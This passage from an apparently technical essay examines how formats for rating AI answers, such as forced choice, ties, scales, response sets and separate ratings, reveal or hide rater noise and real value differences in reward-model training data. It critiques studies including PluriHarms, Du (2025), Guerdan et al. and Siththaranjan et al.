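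In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details it holds on its pupils. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results were differences of more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected. Their stricter count included only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts, or of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. It found 78 clear inconsistencies, or 11.6% of all results.

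The closest thing to a repeated question is a set of 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave the same answer from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 cases, formed one on the spot in 14, and misread the task in four. In the remaining case, they thought the rater had a real but unsettled view. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges fell into the "no real preference" group, but this is weak support for their classification because they used the type of content to decide the cause.

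### Removing inconsistent raters

To test what inconsistency does to the overall results, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each PluriHarms rater an inconsistency ratio for each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores on prompts in the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of her scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores drawn at random from all her ratings. But the prompts in a theme are different questions. Someone who scores a request for methods of self-harm at 95 and a request for safety advice at 10 will have a high ratio, even if she would give the same scores next month.

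*(De)Noise* (2024), a paper on inconsistency between decision-makers, distinguishes consistency over time from consistency across similar inputs. It notes that measuring the second requires deciding which inputs are similar. The ratio measures only consistency across similar inputs, so it does not measure momentary noise.

Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the rest. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but removing the lower-scoring half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

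The researchers also simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different result on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. According to the main text, removing inconsistent raters changed the result for 18.6% of prompts. That figure may combine both counts, since 28 changes would imply about 150 prompts, while 17 would imply only about 91. Small random panels also differ from one another on close votes, and the researchers don't report how often that happened.

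Removing these inconsistent raters could remove a minority view. The more inconsistent raters were, the less harmful they found the prompts overall, with a correlation of −0.65. Some may hold a considered view that fewer requests are dangerous, and so draw finer distinctions within a theme. But noise could produce a similar pattern, because a rater who picks scores at random averages about 50, which looks lenient next to people who score most prompts above 50.

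The filter doesn't seem to remove any demographic group more than others, since age, income, politics, religion and other traits explained little or none of the variation in the ratio. It could still remove people who share a view, because they needn't share a background. The ratio also varied more by theme than by rater, so discarding all of a rater's labels because of her scores on a few themes would waste good data.

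Filtering out raters who answer a repeated question inconsistently can also suppress a minority preference. Suppose 80 raters prefer answer A and flip 5% of the time, while 20 prefer B less strongly and flip 25% of the time. In one round of labels, B gets 19% of the vote, close to its true 20%. If researchers keep only the raters who give the same label twice, B's share falls to 13.5%. The filter removes a larger share of the minority because its preference is weaker, even though nobody is careless.

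Before removing raters, researchers can check whether those raters lean the same way each time they see the same item. Random answers would show no such pattern. This check isn't possible with PluriHarms, which has no repeated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

### Repeat agreement in different formats

None of these experiments shows whether one format makes raters of AI answers more consistent than another. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, reports the most direct comparison. Fifteen annotators judged pairs of AI answers, five using a binary choice, five using a five-point scale and five using a set of sliders. The slider group set levels of support and opposition for each answer, and the interface counted the remainder out of 100% as hesitation. Annotators judged 10% of the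 examples again after a week.

| Format | Repeat agreement | Standard deviation | Between-rater agreement | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 45.2 |
| Five-point scale | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 52.8 |
| Sliders | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 38.1 |

Du concludes that the sliders improve consistency, but different people used each format, so five careful annotators in one group could produce the same result. Du reports no significance test. If the standard deviations describe differences between annotators, the 95% confidence interval for the sliders' advantage over binary choice runs from about −0.04 to 0.26.

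The paper also doesn't define repeat agreement. An annotator who moves a slider from 70% to 72% has not given the same response, so the slider figure presumably gives credit for near matches, which aren't possible with a binary choice.

Another problem is that the printed formula for between-rater agreement on the sliders divides the total distance between all pairs of annotators by twice the number of pairs. Two annotators with completely opposite judgements would therefore get 0.5 instead of 0. If Du used the formula as printed, correcting it lowers the sliders' agreement from 0.79 to 0.58, below the binary group's 0.67.

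The study of health states had a better design, because the same people repeated both the ranking and the time trade-off. Rankings were more reliable in that study, but this may not hold for AI answers. The evidence on repeated preferences between AI answers comes almost entirely from Du's 15 annotators and the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. No experiment seems to have had the same raters judge the same pairs of AI answers twice in each of two formats.

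Such an experiment would also help explain why scores and choices conflict, because noise limits how well any two formats can match. Suppose forced choices match on 82% of repeats, and the winners implied by separate ratings match on 74%, excluding ties. If the format did not affect raters' preferences, and noise were even and independent, the two formats should produce the same winner on about 78% of pairs. A match rate well below that would be evidence that the format had changed raters' judgements.

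## Which formats reveal real differences in values and which hide them

Suppose two groups of raters judge the same pair of answers. In the first group, 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. In the second, everyone finds the answers nearly equal and picks A with probability 0.6. If each rater makes one forced choice, both groups vote 60 to 40, and two raters drawn at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Adding more raters wouldn't help tell the groups apart.

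Other formats would distinguish the two groups. Suppose raters in the first group feel a lead of 2.5 points for their favourite, while those in the second feel a lead of 0.1 points for A. In both groups, momentary noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and raters call a tie when the felt difference is below 0.5 and say "much better" when it is above 1.5.

| What researchers collect | Firmly divided group | Nearly indifferent group |
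|---|---|---|
| One forced choice each | 60% A, 40% B | 60% A, 40% B |
| One choice each, with a tie option | 60% A, 40% B, no ties | 16% A, 7% B, 77% ties |
| One strength label each, with no tie option | 60% "A much better", 40% "B much better" | 60% "A slightly better", 40% "B slightly better" |
| The same forced choice twice | Nearly everyone repeats their answer | 52% repeat their answer |

Ties and strength labels work here because the second group has little preference between the answers. If its raters were careless rather than indifferent, they could give the same strength labels as a firmly divided group, and a researcher could tell the two apart only by repeating the question.

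A few repeats are enough to tell apart groups that differ this sharply. If ten raters from each group answer twice, all ten in the divided group will almost certainly repeat their answers, while all ten in the indifferent group would do so about once in 700 attempts.

### When raters agree on the winner but not on the answers

Comparisons can also hide a disagreement completely. Suppose two raters compare two answers to a user who asks how to lose ten kilos in a month. Both answers describe a crash diet, but A adds a warning, so both raters prefer A. One rater thinks both answers are acceptable and would score them 6 and 5 out of 7, while the other thinks both are harmful and would score them 2 and 1.

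Two raters can give the same forced choice, strength label and ranking even when only one of them objects to both answers. A reward model trained on these labels can't learn about that objection, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preference between them.

Separate ratings show the difference, but the second rater may just be a strict scorer. To check, researchers can have both raters score unrelated answers, such as a pancake recipe. If both give the recipe a 6, general strictness doesn't explain the second rater's 2 and 1 for the diets. Strictness might explain those scores if she gives the recipe a 3 and the first rater gives it a 6.

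Researchers can also check without using the scale, by adding a third answer that declines to give a crash diet and suggests seeing a doctor. If the first rater prefers A to this refusal and the second prefers the refusal to A, they disagree about whether the assistant should answer at all, and differences in how they use the scale can't explain this.

### Letting raters select every reasonable option

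A single rater may also think more than one label is right. A comment might be toxic if the writer meant it and harmless if it was a joke. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. They propose letting raters select every option that could reasonably apply, and call the selected options a response set.

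Their model of how a view becomes a label has three steps:

1. Each rater has a stable response set, the options she would consistently endorse if she judged carefully. The vector $\theta^*$ gives the share of raters with each set.
2. Some raters make mistakes, such as overlooking an option. The matrix $E$ gives the probability that each stable set turns into each reported set.
3. If the format allows only one option, raters with several in mind have to pick. The matrix $F$ gives the probability of each pick.

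The shares of forced-choice labels are then

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

The first step covers what raters have in common and the lasting differences between them, and the second is momentary noise. The third affects only how a judgement is recorded, much as a tie threshold does.

Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic. On careful reading, 20% would select only "yes", 50% only "no" and 30% both. One in ten of those who would select both overlooks the toxic reading and reports only "no". The reported sets are therefore 20% "yes", 53% "no" and 27% both. If raters with both in mind toss a coin when they have to choose, then

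$$O = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0.5\\ 0 & 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.20\\0.53\\0.27\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.335\\0.665\end{pmatrix}$$

Half the raters would find "yes" reasonable, but only 33.5% of forced choices are "yes". Response sets would give 47%, which is still affected by the error but not by forcing raters to choose.

Researchers can't work backwards from the forced choices. Without any errors, all three of these groups would give the same result:

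| Only "yes" | Only "no" | Both | Forced choices for "yes" | Raters who find "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 70% |

A moderator who removes any comment that at least 40% of raters think could be toxic would keep this comment in the first case and remove it in the other two. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible set has its own option. Here, the task would need a "maybe" option and an instruction to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable.

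Response sets, which let raters select more than one answer, help distinguish a conflict between people from a question with several readings. If raters were firmly divided, most would select one answer each. If the prompt were ambiguous, many might select both "A is better" and "B is better" because the answer depends on what the user wanted. An ordinary tie option would group these raters with those who see no difference between A and B.

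### How forced choice can favour the wrong model judge

Guerdan and colleagues developed the model to test how developers choose model judges. Developers usually pick the judge that best matches people's forced choices, but this method can fail. Suppose people think 10 of 100 comments are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless and 30 could be either, and they answer "no" when forced to say whether those 30 are toxic.

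Suppose people judge 10 of 100 comments toxic, 60 harmless and 30 uncertain, and answer "no" on the uncertain ones when they must say whether each comment is toxic. Judge X is also uncertain about those 30 but answers "yes", so it matches people's forced choices on only 70 comments. Judge Y considers the 30 harmless, so it matches on all 100. But if a moderator wants to remove every comment that could be toxic, X flags the same 40 comments as people would, while Y misses 30 of them.

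In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They measured how well each judge filtered content and estimated how common a property was. According to the abstract, judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In an example from the paper's code documentation, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth by the usual method.

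The human data in this comparison is partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values based on how the models behaved when given both formats. The models resolved their uncertainty in very different ways, but the experiments don't show how people resolve theirs. The 31% figure is also the largest loss, and typical losses were smaller.

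The model assumes that everyone with the same response set resolves it with the same probabilities. However, cautious raters might always call a doubtful comment toxic, while others give the writer the benefit of the doubt. That would be a lasting personal difference, and possibly one of values, but the model would attribute it to the format.

Developers don't have to replace all their old labels, because collecting both formats for about 100 items was enough to estimate the missing response sets fairly well in these experiments. It is still unclear whether selecting several options takes people longer. With two or three options it may be quicker, because raters don't have to decide doubtful cases.

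### Splitting disagreement into its parts

With separate ratings, researchers can estimate how much disagreement is lasting by splitting the variance in the scores. The intraclass correlation (ICC) puts a rater's lasting tastes and her lapses of attention into one leftover part. A fuller model separates them:

$$y_{irk} = \mu + a_i + b_r + c_{ir} + e_{irk}$$

$y_{irk}$ is the score that rater $r$ gives answer $i$ on occasion $k$. The average $\mu$, the item part $a_i$ and the rater part $b_r$ (her general level) are the same as for the ICC. The rater-by-item part $c_{ir}$ is the amount she adds to or subtracts from this answer's score every time she rates it. The residual $e_{irk}$ is the part of the score that changes when she rates it again.

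If she scores each answer only once, researchers can't separate the rater-by-item part from the residual. These two invented pairs of raters give identical scores in the first round:

| | A, round 1 | B, round 1 | A, round 2 | B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable tastes, rater 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable tastes, rater 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Noise, rater 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Noise, rater 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

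The same limit applies to more elaborate designs. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) splits scores by patient, model, prompt template and other factors. It has one observation for each combination, so, as the paper notes, the most specific interaction cannot be separated from the residual.

When the same rater scores the same answer twice, the two scores differ only because of the residual. The average squared difference between them is therefore twice the residual variance. Suppose a first round gives a variance of 0.8 for items, 0.5 for raters and 1.0 for the rater-by-item part and the residual together. If repeated scores have an average squared difference of 1.2, the residual variance is 0.6 and the rater-by-item variance is 0.4:

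| Part | Variance | Share of the total | What it may reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.8 | 35% | Quality that raters agree on |
| Rater | 0.5 | 22% | Scale use, or a real difference in standards |
| Rater-by-item | 0.4 | 17% | Personal taste, or a stable difference in reading the task |
| Residual | 0.6 | 26% | Momentary noise |

The rater part is ambiguous for the same reason as the low diet scores, so *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* counts only the rater-by-item part as personal taste and leaves the rater part out of the total. In the example above, that makes personal taste 33% of the lasting variance (0.4 out of 1.2). Counting the rater part as taste too would raise the figure to 53% (0.9 out of 1.7).

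Researchers who study beauty have used repeated ratings for this purpose. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, people rated artworks or faces in two sessions, and the statistical model included terms for the rater, the picture, the session and each pairing of these. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* also used pictures that people had rated more than once. Separate sessions matter because a passing mood can affect two ratings given minutes apart and be mistaken for taste.

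Sadab and Sakhawat found that differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the variance in their emoji scores, the interaction between rater and sentence for 22.9%, and differences between sentences for only 7.3%. They could estimate the interaction because each rater scored eight models' emojis for every sentence. But no rater scored the same item twice, so the residual (32.6%) mixes momentary noise with any lasting preference a rater has for a particular choice of emojis.

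With differences this large, the choice of raters can change a model's rank. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third of the eight models with all three raters. Dropping one rater moved it to first, fourth or eighth, depending on which rater was dropped.

The same reasoning applies to the two groups described at the start. If a choice of A counts as 1 and B as 0, the variance is 0.24 in both groups. Nearly all of that variance comes from differences between raters in the firmly divided group, while all of it is residual in the indifferent group. For choices between two answers, the formula for repeated questions similarly separates differences between raters from residual variance.

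### When a lasting difference concerns values

Asking raters the same question repeatedly can show that 40% of them always pick B, but not why. Suppose a user asks what to do about a headache. Response A explains a dozen possible causes, while response B recommends rest, water and a common painkiller. The instructions ask for the "more useful" answer. Some raters who pick B may want brief, practical advice. Others might prefer to read A themselves but think that "useful" means useful to someone in pain.

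Researchers could test this by asking new raters which answer they would rather receive if they had the headache. If B's share falls from 40% to 10%, the original wording probably accounted for most of the disagreement. If it stays near 40%, a misunderstanding of "useful" is a much less likely explanation.

The new wording has to clarify the question without telling raters what to value. An instruction to prefer shorter answers would also produce agreement, but the raters who wanted a list of causes would still want one.

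Raters' reasons are a second kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues inferred these reasons from the answers, but asking raters is more direct, especially if researchers then use the stated reasons to predict new choices. For example, a rater who says she wants quick advice for a headache should also choose the brief answer about a nosebleed.

Patterns between groups can also help show whether a disagreement reflects real differences in values. If parents of small children choose the more cautious answer about fevers far more often than other raters do, their needs are a plausible explanation. But groups may read the instructions differently, for example if some raters aren't fluent in the language. If researchers test 20 unrelated traits at the usual 5% level, they should also expect about one false pattern.

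The lack of a group pattern is weak evidence against a difference in values, because people of the same age, income and religion can want different things from an assistant.

None of this evidence is conclusive alone. The case that raters really differ in their values is strongest when they still disagree after answering again and after seeing a clearer version of the question, and when the reasons they give for their differences predict their later choices.

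### What a single winner leaves out

Developers usually merge all raters' labels before training a reward model. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied the effect of merging when labels depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. Hidden context could be who the rater is, what she was asked to judge, or a momentary lapse.

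Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and can include information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for people with low incomes. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, so they lose 1 point each. The other 20% need it and gain 10 points each. Including it gains 1.2 points per user on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but in 80% of comparisons users prefer the answer without it. A reward model trained on those comparisons will learn to score answers higher when they leave it out.

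Merging labels does not always favor the answer that most raters prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on merged labels ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to one of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any reward.

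The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks B first. B's score rises because it beats C by a wide margin, even though that margin doesn't show whether people prefer B to A.

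The ranking also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended to like B least, its average would fall to 40% and A would come first. Paid workers may have little interest in doing this, but members of the public voting for a favourite model might.

No other method of training on comparisons fully solves the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value, because comparisons don't show how much each person gains or loses. Regression on numerical scores can recover the average, but only if a point means the same thing to everyone. Averages also give more influence to people with extreme preferences. That helps the students who need grants, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous in other cases.

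A reward model trained on merged labels still ranks answers by their average value if personal deviations from that average are independent and follow the same ordinary distribution for every answer. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others do, as the grant information does.

To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of rewards, as Zhang and colleagues later did. They then calculated

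$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance between answers' average rewards}}{\text{variance between averages} + \text{average variance within an answer}}$$

A lower $r^2$ means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation. They tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness:

| Training data | $r^2$, first version of the model | $r^2$, second version |
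|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest when the researchers merged labels that answered two different questions. The method therefore detected a known conflict. But the two versions give quite different values for the same data, so a single $r^2$ means little without another dataset for comparison. The method also can't show whether the hidden context is a difference in values, a second question or momentary noise, because the model treats all three the same way.

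### Predicting how people will divide

In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model can predict a divided vote. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and had three annotators sort the prompts by whether they had a single correct answer, such as the capital of France, or several, such as the best season.

The annotators also estimated how many of 10 people would prefer each answer. This format lets a rater acknowledge a preference she doesn't share. For example, she may prefer A but expect only 2 of the 10 to agree.

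The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.802 for prompts with one correct answer, but only 0.572 for prompts with several. The average error was also larger for prompts with several, at 26 percentage points compared with 16, so the model seems to predict divided votes less well. The correlations alone wouldn't show this, because votes that are all fairly close would lower a correlation even if the predictions were good.

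Padmakumar and colleagues then asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times and used the votes to set a margin:

$$m = \frac{|\text{votes for A} - 5|}{5}$$

The margin is 1 if all ten votes favour A, 0.4 if seven do, and 0 if the votes split evenly. The larger the margin, the more the preferred answer's reward had to exceed the other's during training. This raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626 for prompts with several correct answers, and left it almost unchanged for prompts with only one (0.799).

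That is a small gain on 106 test pairs. The target is three people's guesses about how others would vote, and nobody checked those guesses against an actual vote of the population. Ten answers from one language model may also vary for different reasons than ten people's answers do. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on using models in place of diverse raters is mixed, and they say that collecting several human labels per pair is better but more expensive.

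Even a perfect prediction of a 60–40 vote would not distinguish the two groups described at the start. The prediction would be a good reason not to train too confidently on A, but choosing a remedy requires knowing whether the 40% care about the difference. Pairs on which raters have clear, opposing preferences therefore need to be treated separately from close calls.

### When disagreement is an error

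Some formats reduce disagreement by telling raters what to look for. This is appropriate for questions whose answers don't depend on a rater's values, such as whether a program runs, whether a quotation appears in a source, or whether a translation leaves out a sentence. For these questions, a checklist, worked examples or a request for supporting evidence can stop raters from missing things.

Combining labels makes sense when there is a correct answer. If five raters are each right 65% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 76% of the time. A majority of 101 such raters is almost always right. On a matter of taste, a larger panel only makes the majority's preference more repeatable.

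The same formats work well when a policy is already set. Suppose a developer has decided that its assistant must not state doses for prescription drugs. Whether an answer states a dose is nearly always a factual question, so raters should give the same label whether or not they like the rule. When they disagree, the developer should first look for unclear wording or missed details.

This argument depends on someone having the authority to set the policy and good reasons for it. People can agree that an answer breaks a rule without agreeing that the rule is right. Developers can ask about the two separately: "Does this answer state a dose?" and "Would you want the assistant to state one?" The first question can have strict instructions and known test cases, but the second shouldn't, because it is meant to find out what people want.

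A single question about overall quality often combines judgements of fact with personal preferences. For example, one answer may contain a false date while the other is tediously long. If raters first check the facts, ideally against a source, and then say which answer they would rather receive, researchers can correct factual errors in the ratings without erasing differences in preference.

### Matching formats with checks

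These checks are most useful on a sample of items, since applying all of them to a whole dataset would be expensive.

| Format | What it can show | What it can hide | Check to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Which answer a rater picks when she has to | Indifference, strength of preference, and objections to both answers | Repeat some pairs, half of them with the sides swapped |
| Choice with a tie option | Whether a difference is large enough for her to name a winner | Slight preferences, and the reason for a tie | Ask what each tie means, and compare how often raters use it |
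| Strength-of-preference scale | Firm opposition as distinct from slight preferences | Momentary noise, and differences in what "much better" means | Repeat some pairs, and report agreement on the winner separately |
| Separate ratings | Whether she finds an answer good or bad in itself | Small differences that round to the same score, and real standards that look like scale use | Have everyone score the same reference answers, and repeat some items |
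| Ranking or best–worst scaling | The order of several answers | The size of the gaps, cycles, and whether any answer is acceptable | Ask about some pairs separately, and include a refusal among the answers |
| Critique-then-rate | Reasons, including opposite reasons for the same choice | Qualities that are hard to describe, and what she would have chosen without writing | Have some raters skip the critique, and test the reasons on new pairs |
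| Selecting every reasonable option | Whether one rater sees several defensible labels | Which label she would choose, and how strongly | Collect forced choices from the same raters on about 100 of the items |
| Checklist or fixed scoring rule | Whether an answer meets a stated standard | Raters' own priorities, and objections to the standard | Include items with known answers, and ask about preferences separately |
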